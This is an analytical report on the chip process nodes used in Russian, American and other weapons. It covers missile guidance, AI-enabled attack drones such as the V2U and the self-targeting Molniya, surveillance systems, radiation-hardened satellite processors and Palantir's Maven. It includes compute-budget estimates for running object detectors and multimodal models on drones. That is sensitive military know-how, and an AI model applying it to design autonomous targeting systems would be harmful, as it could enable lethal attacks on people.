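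Russia imported the Cyclone II, a 90 nm chip, even though RUSI puts the limit of Russian processor production at 90 nm, so node size alone doesn't explain the imports. The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease* found only five FPGA models on offer from two Russian plants, with specifications close to those of the simplest American FPGAs. An FPGA also needs design software and engineers who know how to use it, and Russian defence firms advertise for people with experience of the Altera and Xilinx brands.

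### Other missiles, and other countries

The Kh-101 cruise missile has an even older FPGA in its navigation system, Xilinx's XC2V1000. It belongs to a 150 nm family from 2001 and has 11,520 logic cells. The Insider compared it with a top Xilinx model that has 8.9 million cells and costs about a thousand times as much. The missile's onboard computer includes a 16-megabit (2-megabyte) Cypress memory chip, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Electronic computing machine "Baget-62-037" of the Kh-101 rocket*. The marking 1349 on that chip suggests it was made in late 2013.

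B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* reports that Ukrainian intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems by August 2026. The 78% figure comes from the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO and concerns the Iskander, a short-range missile system. Such figures measure dependence on foreign suppliers and are weak evidence of how advanced the chips are.

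Official totals of foreign parts for single attacks need more caution. After a raid in October 2025, the President of Ukraine said that nine Kalibr cruise missiles contained 405 foreign parts and two Kinzhal ballistic missiles contained 192. That is exactly 45 per Kalibr and 96 per Kinzhal, so officials probably multiplied a standard count for each model by the number launched.

Much less public data exists on American and Chinese weapons than on Russian ones. The American data comes largely from individual teardowns, such as the one in Hackaday's *Teardown of FGM-148 Javelin Missile's Guidance Computer* (2023). China has no public inventory comparable to Ukraine's portal, only general statements, such as one that the weapons of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) run on 45 and 28 nm chips. The argument therefore rests mostly on Russian weapons, and Russia may use old chips partly because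 it has trouble getting new ones. JDAM is a useful check because American engineers had access to the world's best chips, yet its first version predates every node in the 90 nm class and below.

### From part number to node

An analyst can usually identify an FPGA's node from its family, because manufacturers advertise the process used for each family. The match isn't always exact, because a manufacturer can change the process after a family goes on sale. Altera did this when it moved the Cyclone III to a slightly smaller process, according to *PCN0904 Cyclone III family process shrink from 65 nm to 60 nm*, a customer notice on Intel's site. Later families also don't always have smaller nodes. Intel lists the Cyclone V at 28 nm and the more recent Cyclone 10 LP at 65 nm, and recommends both for new designs.

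Microcontrollers, memory and analogue chips are harder to trace to a process node. Their makers often leave the node out of the data sheet and may move a product to another factory without renaming it. For many of these parts, an analyst can only infer a range of nodes from the type of chip and its launch date. The date stamped on a chip doesn't help much because it shows when the chip was made, not when it was designed, as with the Cyclone II from 2018.

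The marking may also be false. Byrne and colleagues thought most of the parts were genuine, but they warned of counterfeits on the grey market and suggested X-rays as a further check. They could not identify a small number of parts, possibly because the manufacturers had stopped making them. If so, the oldest chips are slightly underrepresented in their data.

### What wreckage leaves out

Investigators can examine only the parts that survive from weapons Russia has fired or lost. Militarnyi's *Imported components found in Russian Tornado-S guidance systems* notes that the guidance units of these rockets are often found relatively undamaged. A seeker in the nose of a missile that hits a building at full speed is probably less likely to survive. Recovered parts may therefore overrepresent navigation electronics, which need little computation, and underrepresent seekers, which need more.

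Russia has also held back some of its best weapons. RUSI reported in 2025 that Russia had not used the long-range 40N6 air-defence missile in Ukraine and had fired the 48N6 only sparingly. Because missiles stay in production for so long, even recent wreckage can reflect old design choices.

The purpose of the inspections also biases the results. RUSI and the Ukrainian portal were looking for foreign parts whose supply governments could cut off, so a board full of Russian chips, like the one from the Tornado-S, adds little or nothing to their totals.

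Still, a rocket that lands within about 15 metres of its aim point after flying 120 km shows that 90 nm chips are good enough for navigation, whatever else Russia has in storage. The wreckage is much weaker evidence about the newest seekers.

### Where guidance needs more arithmetic

Tracking a target in images doesn't in itself require a modern chip. The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile in service since 1996, has an infrared seeker with only 64 by 64 pixels. The gunner marks the target before launch, and the missile follows it from one image to the next. A simple tracker can do this by comparing a stored patch of 16 by 16 pixels with 289 nearby positions in each new image. That takes about 74,000 multiplications per image, or 2.2 million a second at 30 images a second, which is fewer than the navigation filter needs.

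The computing load rises steeply when the weapon has to identify objects in images by itself. ResNet-50, the image-recognition network in IBM's NorthPole tests, needs about 4 billion multiplications per image. At 30 images a second, that is 120 billion multiplications a second, about 35,000 times the load of the filter and 67 times what the Tornado-S's FPGA could do at the speed assumed above. The network's parameters would take up about 25 megabytes at 8 bits each, while the Kh-101's memory chip holds 2 megabytes.

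Newer radar seekers also need more processing, though the increase is smaller. Seekers can sort echoes by distance and speed using a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. For example, processing 1,024 samples from each of 64 pulses takes about 5 million operations per channel, or 260 million a second at 50 repetitions a second. An older seeker does this for one or a few receiving channels. A newer one may use an active electronically scanned array, in which many small elements each transmit and receive, so the radar can steer its beam without moving the antenna. If the seeker digitises 16 channels separately, it needs more than 4 billion operations a second, not counting the work of combining the channels or filtering out jamming. A 28 nm FPGA with a few hundred multipliers can handle that load.

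The ground computers that support air-defence missiles do heavier tracking work but also use mature chips. RUSI traced the computers of Russia's S-400 system to a family of Russian-designed processors. One needs a 90 nm process, and the newest, from 2018, needs 28 nm, which Russia can't produce itself.

More demanding electronics are now appearing in the wreckage. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence published details of parts from the Kinzhal's active seeker and from a passive seeker that guides Shahed-type attack drones towards air-defence radar emissions. Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* reports that the same update included an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module for running neural networks, from the new S-71 cruise missile.

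## Running AI on board drones and missiles

The Jetson Orin in the S-71 missile is a palm-sized commercial computer that Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that must interpret camera images on the spot. Since June 2025, Ukrainian investigators have reported finding the same model in three kinds of Russian drone. The Orin's 8 nm processor is many generations newer than the 90 nm FPGA in the Tornado-S rocket, but it is still a middle-node chip. Jamming is probably the main reason Russia puts that much computing power into single-use weapons.

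### Why the computing moves on board

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out those signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has the advantage at the end of an attack. If the operator is 20 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 400 times as strongly. Hills and buildings can also block the link as the drone descends. A drone flying at 40 m/s that loses contact two seconds before impact covers the last 80 metres without steering commands.

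According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drones have to run inference on board because jamming makes it infeasible to rely on remote servers, and limits on size, weight and power put the most advanced chips out of reach. Those limits clearly rule out data-centre accelerators such as the H100, which draws up to 700 watts. They are less of a barrier to chips made on the newest process nodes, since the leading-edge processor in a high-end phone uses only a few watts.

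Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but CSIS notes that the cable's weight reduces payload and endurance. Russia took a different approach with the V2U, an attack drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no modem. The V2U also has only one satellite navigation module. Ukrainian military intelligence took this as a sign that jamming had led Russia to give up on satellite navigation for this drone, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet Liga.

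### Detection, tracking and terrain matching

The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that finds and labels objects in images and that developers can retrain on their own images. CSIS also says that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. This seems inconsistent with using YOLOv5, which assigns every object it finds to a category it learned in training.

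Tracking a target is simpler than identifying it, as the Javelin shows. The Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood, relies on tracking. If the link fails after the operator has locked on to a target, the drone keeps flying towards the high-contrast moving object in its camera image without identifying the object.

All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have this function, according to CSIS. The drone reportedly cost about $300 at first, while common estimates for the more sophisticated Lancet are around $50,000. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. The most widely used form of onboard AI therefore needs very little computing power.

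Terrain matching can replace satellite navigation. The weapon's computer compares camera images or altimeter readings with a stored map, and the best match gives the weapon's position. The American Tomahawk cruise missile used both methods in the 1980s. Comparing a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with 10,000 positions on a stored image takes about 41 million multiplications, which even an old processor can do in about a second. Snow or a change of season can make this simple comparison fail, and neural networks that work better in these conditions need more arithmetic.

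### A computing budget for recognition

The peak speed that a detector needs from a chip is roughly

peak speed = operations per image × images per second × number of cameras / u

where u is the fraction of its peak speed that the chip reaches in practice.

YOLOv8n, a small detector from the same family as YOLOv5, takes about 8.7 billion operations to process an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Processing 30 images a second from one camera therefore takes about 0.26 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The chip's peak speed has to be higher than that, because chips can run well below their peak. Google's first TPU reached only 3 per cent of its peak on its worst model. The table assumes that chips reach 20 per cent. Its large detector, YOLOv8x, needs about 258 billion operations for an image of the same size.

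| Task, at 30 images per second | TOPS before losses | Peak TOPS needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector, 640 × 640 pixels, one camera | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Small detector, 1,280 × 1,280 pixels, one camera | 1.0 | 5 |
| Small detector, 1,280 × 1,280 pixels, two cameras | 2.1 | 10 |
| Large detector, 640 × 640 pixels, one camera | 7.7 | 39 |
| Large detector, 1,280 × 1,280 pixels, two cameras | 62 | 310 |

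Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples the computing needed. Higher resolution lets a drone recognise the same object from further away, so designers have a reason to accept the extra computing. Adding a second camera, such as a thermal one for night attacks, doubles the computing again. The most demanding task in the table needs about 240 times as much computing as the least demanding.

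The next table gives the peak speeds of some chips that could do this work. *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022), a presentation by an Nvidia engineer, lists Orin's process as "Samsung 8nm" and its top speed as 275 TOPS. The table again halves Nvidia's ratings because they count multiplications that the chip skips. Nvidia says that all Jetson Orin modules share one chip architecture, which implies that the small modules from Russian weapons use the same node. The smaller Orin NX can be set to draw 10 to 25 watts.

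| Chip | Node | Peak TOPS | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 processor | 28 nm | 0.05 (32-bit) | about 6 for the whole board |
| First TPU | 28 nm | 92 | 75 |
| NXP i.MX 8M Plus | 14 nm | 2.3 | a few |
| Jetson Orin NX (16 GB) | 8 nm | 50 | 10–25 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8 nm | 138 | 15–60 |

The Raspberry Pi's general-purpose processor could run the small detector on five or six images a second at best, and probably fewer. The TPU, also a 28 nm chip, is far faster than the task requires. A much smaller chip of the same kind, at the same 1.2 TOPS per watt, could deliver the necessary 1.3 TOPS for about a watt, but the drone would still need a processor for its other functions. The 14 nm NXP chip, a commercial part for cameras and industrial machines, can handle the task by itself. An Orin NX would use less than 3 per cent of its peak speed.

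The newer node becomes useful for the more demanding tasks further down the first table. Running the large detector with one camera would take up most of an Orin NX, and running it with two high-resolution cameras would need more computing power than even the AGX Orin has. At each chip's peak efficiency, the two-camera task would take about 260 watts on a chip like the TPU, 135 on the AGX Orin and 107 on the 4 nm H100. A drone small enough for a soldier to carry might need 200 watts to stay in the air. A 20-watt computer would shorten its flight by about 9 per cent, and a 135-watt one by 40 per cent.

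### Raspberry Pi and Jetson computers in Russian weapons

In September 2025 Ukrainian intelligence listed a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, in the "tracker" of the Geran-3, a jet-powered attack drone (War & Sanctions, *Geran-3 UAV*, 2025). The board's processor is a mature 28 nm chip. The board may have nothing to do with recognising targets. heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* notes that Ukrainian intelligence did not explain which sensors the tracker processes data from.

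Russia may have started using the boards much earlier. Litnarovych writes in *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Santions* that Russia reportedly began fitting the Raspberry Pi 4 to Geran drones in 2023. The article also cites a February 2026 claim by a Telegram channel linked to Ukraine's armed forces that Russia had bought more than 40,000 of the boards. The channel is weak evidence for so large a figure. Ukrainian intelligence has separately reported that the Molniya-2R reconnaissance drone carries a Raspberry Pi 5, whose main processor is a 16 nm chip, alongside a Chinese mini-PC that runs Windows 11.

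Jetson modules are better evidence of onboard AI, because people buy them to run neural networks. A ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone contained the older Jetson TX2, which has a 16 nm chip. JetsonHacks (2021), a site for Jetson developers, reports that the rest of the family went from 20 nm in the Jetson Nano to 12 nm in the Xavier and 8 nm in the Orin. Across these three modules, the number of transistors rose from about 2 billion to 7 billion and then 17 billion.

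In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence announced that Russia's V2U drone contained an Nvidia Orin module. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the module was part of a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer. CSIS and the technology site Tom's Hardware also report the Nvidia module, but name Leetop's A603 carrier board instead. The same month, an Orin appeared in a new version of the Shahed-136 that has a camera. UNITED24 Media cited a Telegram analysis that compared the drone's machine vision to a missile's seeker because it steers the drone onto its target at the end of the flight.

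The S-71 followed in August 2026. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only, in *War&Sanctions* (2026), that the Orin "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reported analysts' view that the computer probably processes images from a Chinese Honpho camera to find and home in on targets. But Ukrainian intelligence listed that camera model under the Geran-4 drone, so this account may mix parts from two weapons.

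Accounts also differ on when the S-71's module was made. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says its markings date it to March 2025, while HotHardware says October 2025. Either way, the chip was new when Russia obtained it.

Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022. In 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, the company said in 2026 that many resellers sold second-hand Jetsons and that it could not track products after selling them. Both of the 2026 claims are plausible, because Jetsons cost a few hundred dollars and laboratories and robotics companies around the world use them.

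In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026), an American lawyer, counted only nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 components in Ukraine's database in November 2026. An entry records that investigators identified a part in some type of weapon, not how many they found, so nine entries could represent nine modules or thousands.

CSIS counted every drone part that could in theory support AI and got a much larger number. In January 2026, its count included 465 processors, 122 memory components and 118 sensors. Switzerland accounted for more than a fifth of the processors, and many of those are probably STMicroelectronics microcontrollers, which can steer a drone but can run only very small neural networks. The Nvidia entries are therefore a better guide to the use of advanced image recognition, though they may miss weapons that use other chips for it.

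### The self-targeting drones at Zaporizhzhia

From May to July 2026 Russia tested a different kind of Molniya at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) says these drones had Jetson Orin computers and could select a specific target without an operator's approval. On 6 July one of them exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system.

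The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones from the attack. Each had an Nvidia module, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

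The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could steer the drones or call them off. But a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link, so the claim that they chose their own targets depends on the software. Ukrainian experts said they found images of the terrain on one unencrypted module, along with code listing the kinds of object that the drone had been trained to attack. They inferred from the code, which they have not published, and from the flight path that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it had then picked out the propane tanks by itself.

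Jackson reports that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story in November 2026 and found no credible evidence that it was false. Snopes still declined to rate the story because it lacked primary evidence, such as confirmation from Russian forces. The Ukrainian account of how the system works is probably right, since the hardware and the lack of antennas fit it well. The drone's target when it exploded is less certain.

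According to The Insider, the drone in this attack failed to get around a building near the petrol station and never reached its target. Recognising a propane tank doesn't help if the drone can't find a clear path to it, and avoiding obstacles at speed requires more sensing and computing, or a better flight plan. The published evidence doesn't show whether a faster chip would have helped.

### Processors in American, Chinese and Ukrainian drones

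Drones from other countries use chips from similar generations, as far as their makers disclose them. The American company Skydio supplies reconnaissance drones to the US Army. Its X10 has a Jetson Orin and a 7 nm Qualcomm processor derived from a phone chip. Its earlier military model, the X2D, used the same 16 nm Nvidia processor as the Jetson TX2 in the Russian ZALA drone. Skydio can buy whatever chips it likes, so its choices suggest that sanctions are not the only reason Russia uses these chips.

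In 2016, the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom 4, a drone that could follow a person and avoid obstacles. It used a 28 nm vision processor, the Myriad 2. DJI sells its drones for civilian use, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies both fly them in Ukraine. The PLA does not disclose which processors its own combat drones use, and those processors may well be newer.

Most Ukrainian manufacturers of combat drones keep their processors secret, with good reason. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy, with humans still overseeing decisions to attack. Ukraine has since begun testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times.

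### Whether weapon autonomy depends on middle-node chips

The evidence supports the claim that today's autonomous weapons work with cheap middle-node chips, but it is weaker evidence that they need them. A Jetson found in wreckage shows that its chip was good enough for the designers, who may have chosen it for its software, for its camera connections or because many engineers already knew how to use it. By the budget above, a mature-node chip with the right circuits could run a small detector.

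Somebody would have to pay to develop that chip, though, and the ready-made products with the best software use chips made at 16 nm or below. The Jetson is also affordable even for a very cheap drone. At 500 dollars each, modules for all 2,200 Molniya-2 drones that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 would have cost 1.1 million dollars. Adding a module would have more than doubled the price of the simplest Molniya, but the drone would still have cost far less than a Lancet.

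The term "middle node" can also understate how advanced the Orin is, because its chip is leading-edge by the National Academies' definition. An armed force that relies on Orin modules depends on one of the few manufacturers that have reached 10 nm or below. If it lost access to the modules, it could switch to 14 or 16 nm chips, which more companies can make, and would mainly have to accept lower resolution, fewer cameras or a smaller model.

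### What could require a leading-edge chip

Language models on board would not necessarily need a newer node. The largest Orin reads 205 gigabytes a second from memory. With a 4-gigabyte model (8 billion parameters at 4 bits each), that limits it to about 51 tokens, or pieces of words, a second, which is faster than most people read. Faster memory would raise that limit more than smaller transistors would.

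Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, are much more demanding. In principle, a drone with such a model could follow a written instruction to attack a crane truck but not the ambulance beside it, without specific training on either vehicle. These models turn an image into several hundred tokens, and processing each token takes about two operations per parameter. At 600 tokens per image, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 9.6 trillion operations per image. At the 20 per cent utilisation assumed above, processing one image a second would require a peak speed of 48 TOPS, nearly all of an Orin NX's capacity. Thirty images a second would require 1,440 TOPS, about 70 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

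A drone would rarely need to analyze every image in such detail, so the lower figure is more realistic for the near future, but larger models would raise it in proportion. Nvidia already sells the Jetson Thor, a successor to the Orin for this kind of work, which has a leading-edge chip and draws 40 to 130 watts. That is too much power for a small battery-powered drone, but a jet-powered drone or a large missile could supply it.

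Drone swarms need less computing than is often assumed. CSIS reports that six or seven V2U drones can fly in formation and may recognise each other by markings on their wings, though it stresses that this is an interpretation of their behaviour. If so, the detector already running on each drone only has to recognise one more category. Dividing targets among the drones also takes little computing. A standard method assigns n drones to n targets in roughly n³ steps, or about a million steps for 100 drones. Communicating under jamming and dealing with losses are harder problems. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded one.

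Commercial practice may put leading-edge chips in weapons before any of these tasks requires them. Phone makers order such chips by the tens of millions, and drone suppliers adapt older phone chip designs, as Qualcomm did for Skydio's X10. As 5 nm and 4 nm phone chips age and get cheaper, some will probably end up in attack drones that could have used older chips.

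## Surveillance from cameras, radars and satellites

A surveillance system may have to watch a city or a stretch of ocean for weeks, whereas an attack drone has to find one target within minutes. Sensors first turn light or radio waves into digital data. A computer next to the sensor then processes the data, usually by cutting it down to what a radio link can carry. Finally, a data centre pools the output of many sensors and searches it for targets. Each stage suits a different kind of chip, so a single surveillance system usually uses chips from several generations.

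| Stage | Main chips | Usual node |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing with cameras | Image sensors | 65–180 nm for the pixels |
| Sensing with radar | Gallium nitride and gallium arsenide amplifiers | 40–250 nm |
| First processing | FPGAs and vision processors | 7–65 nm |
| Analysis of pooled data | Data-centre accelerators and CPUs | 4–7 nm for recent commercial accelerators |

### Image sensors and radio chips

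With the same lens and exposure, a pixel half as wide collects a quarter as much light. Designers who want a wider view without losing detail therefore tend to add sensors rather than shrink the pixels. ARGUS-IS, an airborne camera developed for the US military research agency DARPA, had 368 sensors of 5 megapixels each, according to its designers in *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*. Together the sensors produced a picture of about 1.8 billion pixels.

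Radars depend more on the material of the chip than on its node. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. If nothing else changes,

maximum range ∝ (transmitted power)^¼

Doubling a radar's transmit power extends its range by only 19 per cent, and extending the range by 50 per cent takes five times the power. Gallium nitride helps because it withstands an electric field about ten times as strong as silicon can, so an amplifier made from it can run at a higher voltage and deliver more power from the same area. Gallium arsenide handles less power, but electrons move through it faster than through silicon, which suits it to receivers that must amplify faint high-frequency echoes without adding much noise.

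Both materials are compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements, and both need gallium, a metal whose export China has restricted. The factories that make them differ from those that make processors. The National Academies committee found that defence suppliers typically use 6-inch wafers, half the diameter of those in modern logic fabs, and that the Pentagon has sustained this industry at a scale it can afford. A new material takes about ten years to go from invention to production.

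The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Underwrites the US Defense Industrial Complex*, written before the CHIPS Act became law in 2022, reported that Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and other American contractors run their own compound-semiconductor fabs. Taiwan's WIN Semiconductors earned 79 per cent of the revenue of foundries that make gallium arsenide chips for other companies, but the article did not specify how much of WIN's share came from military work. The digital side of a radar depended more directly on Taiwan, because TSMC was the leading manufacturer of the FPGAs that process the signals. A radar can therefore contain an amplifier from its contractor's own fab and an FPGA made in Taiwan.

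### Processing on the aircraft or sending the data home

ARGUS-IS is a good example of why surveillance aircraft carry their own computers. New Atlas gives its output as 12 images a second at 12 bits per pixel, so the raw data rate was

1.8 billion pixels × 12 bits × 12 images per second = 259 billion bits per second

The radio link in the 2008 design carried 274 million bits per second, about a 950th of the camera's uncompressed output. Even if video compression shrank the data by a factor of 50, the camera would still produce about 19 times as much as the link could carry. sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2010) gives a rate of 15 images a second, at which the uncompressed output would be nearly 1,200 times the link's capacity.

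One solution is to send only the parts of the picture that someone on the ground wants to see. A window of 640 by 480 pixels takes 44 million bits per second uncompressed, so the link could carry six of them, or about 60 with tenfold compression. The onboard computer could instead find the moving objects and send only their positions. At 200 bits per object, updating 10,000 vehicles once a second would use less than 1 per cent of the link. But analysts could not check for anything the computer had missed unless the aircraft also stored the images.

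According to sUAS News, the ARGUS-IS computer could do more than 10 trillion operations per second (10 TOPS). That comes to about 370 operations per pixel at 15 images a second, which is enough to line up successive images, mark what has moved and compress the result. The designers used FPGAs, and most of those on the market in 2008 were made at 65 nm or larger. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multi-Aperture Sparse Imager Video System* describes a similar 880-megapixel camera, which flew on the US Army's Constant Hawk aircraft with an onboard processor to analyse the images in real time.

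Recognising objects with a neural network takes far more computing than detecting motion. The small detector discussed earlier for drones needs about 21,000 operations per pixel. Running it on every ARGUS-IS image would take about 460 TOPS, which requires chips with a combined peak of 2,300 TOPS if they again reach 20 per cent of their peak. Seventeen of Nvidia's 8 nm AGX Orin modules could do this using about 1 kilowatt. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, could also do it, but the aircraft would need 25 of them, drawing 1.9 kilowatts, plus host computers.

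A large aircraft could supply either amount of power. Analysing one image a second instead of twelve would cut the requirement to two Orins or three of the old TPUs, and that rate might be enough for vehicles in traffic. In this case a newer node saves weight and fuel, which matters most on small aircraft that must stay up for a long time.

### Heat and power on satellites

Satellites are even more limited in how much data they can send. One in low orbit can usually reach a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time, and many of its photographs show nothing but cloud. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) cites the European Space Agency's Φsat-1, which used a neural network to discard cloudy images before transmission. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time, so such a filter could free much of a satellite's transmission capacity. Φsat-1 ran its network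 on the Myriad 2, the 28 nm vision processor also used in DJI's Phantom 4 drone.

Cooling limits how large a network a satellite can run. There is no air in space to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A radiator at 27 °C gives off roughly 400 watts per square metre, so one 700-watt H100 would need about 1.7 square metres of radiator, before counting heat from the Sun and the Earth. The satellite also has to run on batteries while it is in the Earth's shadow.

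Li and colleagues ran tests on BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite with commercial computing hardware, and found that temperature and available energy limited how much of its computing capacity was usable. In another test, heat interrupted a model that works with both images and text, so the software had to be able to save its state and resume. A processor that does more work per watt helps with both limits, so satellites have a stronger reason than large aircraft to use newer nodes.

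### What radiation does to a processor

A single radiation particle can flip bits, crash a processor or cause a short circuit called latch-up, which can destroy the chip. Radiation also damages chips slowly over years of exposure, and this damage depends on the total dose, which engineers measure in rads.

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on an AI accelerator for satellites, gives error rates for a commercial 28 nm memory. The rate is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bit flips per bit per day in low orbit and roughly nine times that in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. A chip with 100 megabytes of this memory would have one error every two or three days in low orbit and nearly four a day in geostationary orbit. During an extreme solar event, the rate in geostationary orbit can briefly reach 10⁻² per bit per day, or 8 million errors a day in the same chip.

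Radiation-hardened chips use larger or duplicated memory cells, error correction, and often an insulating layer under the transistors that reduces the charge they collect from a particle strike. These measures take up area and slow the chip down. They also take years to develop and test, so hardened parts are usually several generations behind commercial ones.

| Processor | Node | Status |
|---|---|---|
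| BAE Systems RAD750 | 150–250 nm | In use since the early 2000s |
| BAE Systems RAD5545 | 45 nm | In use |
| BAE Systems Endura | 45 nm | Development units on sale |
| Microchip PIC64-HPSC | 12 nm | In NASA tests since February 2026 |
| AMD space-grade Versal | 7 nm | In use |

BAE Systems delivered its first radios with the RAD5545 chip to the American contractor Lockheed Martin for future space missions, whose intended uses include national security and surveillance (BAE Systems, 2020). An older BAE Systems brochure lists the chip family's node as 45 nm. *RAD5545 SpaceVPX Multi-core single-board computer* (BAE Systems, 2025) rates the board at 5.6 billion operations per second and 35 watts. The board can absorb 100,000 rads of radiation, and the company expects about one flipped bit per board every 1,000 days.

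That reliability comes with very little computing power for AI. At 20 per cent of its peak speed, the RAD5545 would take more than five hours to search a one-billion-pixel satellite image with the small detector. The PIC64-HPSC, which Microchip developed with NASA, would take under a minute. Flaherty's *Eight core RISC-V processor and TSN switch for AI space designs* reports that the chip reaches up to 2 TOPS and that GlobalFoundries makes it in the United States at 12 nm. Much of the improvement comes from circuits for neural-network arithmetic, which the RAD5545 lacks. NASA's *Hello Universe* reports that early tests indicate 500 times the performance of current hardened chips, and that defence companies already have samples.

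The Pentagon is moving to 12 nm too. It chose BAE Systems to qualify a radiation-hardened 12 nm process as a successor to 45 nm (BAE Systems, 2021). By November 2025 customers could design their own chips for it, according to ASDNews' *BAE Systems Advances RH12 Storefront With New Radiation-hardened Circuit Technology* (2025). But BAE still makes its new Endura processor at 45 nm. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems Endura SoC combines radiation tolerance and high-performance space processing* reports that the company tested Endura for both natural and "strategic" radiation, the latter meaning the effects of nuclear explosions. A satellite that must keep working during a nuclear war has good reason to use an older process with a long record.

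### 7 nm parts and shielded commercial chips

AMD's space-grade Versal combines an FPGA, AI circuits and ordinary processor cores on one 7 nm chip. AMD offers it for missions of up to seven years and calls it radiation-tolerant, a weaker claim than radiation-hardened. AMD announced in *Available for Order* (2025) that a second model had qualified for spaceflight. It also plans a successor from a commercial family with up to 184 TOPS, which could search the billion-pixel image in less than a second. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX's Starlink satellites use the 7 nm Versal and an 18 nm microcontroller. Starlink is a communications network, but the same parts would suit an imaging satellite in a similar orbit.

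A cheaper approach is to put an ordinary data-centre chip behind shielding. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues exposed Google's Trillium TPU and its host server to a proton beam (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). They estimated that a chip in low orbit behind 10 mm of aluminium would absorb 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, while the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000.

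Single-particle faults were more of a problem than the total dose. The TPU silently produced a wrong result about once every 17 rads, or roughly once every six weeks in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered this rate, about one error in 3 million, probably acceptable for inference, but said the effect on training needed more study. They added that chips had become less sensitive to radiation as nodes shrank, but that this trend doesn't continue beyond 5 nm. Google hopes to build data centres in orbit, so it has an interest in good results, though it also published the failures.

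The radiation dose depends heavily on the orbit. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates about 1,000 rads a year at an altitude of 1,600 km, even behind 20 mm of water and aluminium. At that rate, Trillium's memory could start to malfunction after two years. The paper also cites NASA tests in which commercial GPUs withstood 6,000 rads without permanent failure but sometimes needed restarting. Shielding is also heavy, at 27 kg per square metre for 10 mm of aluminium.

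*Space-CIM* (2026) reports that a company has already run an H100 in orbit and used it to train a small language model. An armed force with many cheap satellites in low orbit may accept occasional restarts in exchange for that much computing power. Restarts would be much harder to accept on a missile-warning satellite in a high orbit, because one at the wrong moment could cause it to miss a launch.

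### The Maven Smart System

The largest documented military system for analysing pooled surveillance data is the Maven Smart System, from the American software company Palantir. It combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure measures the pace of the campaign, not how many of the targets Maven's AI found or how many of its suggestions were wrong.

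Maven is still growing. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licensing on 1 October 2026. Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

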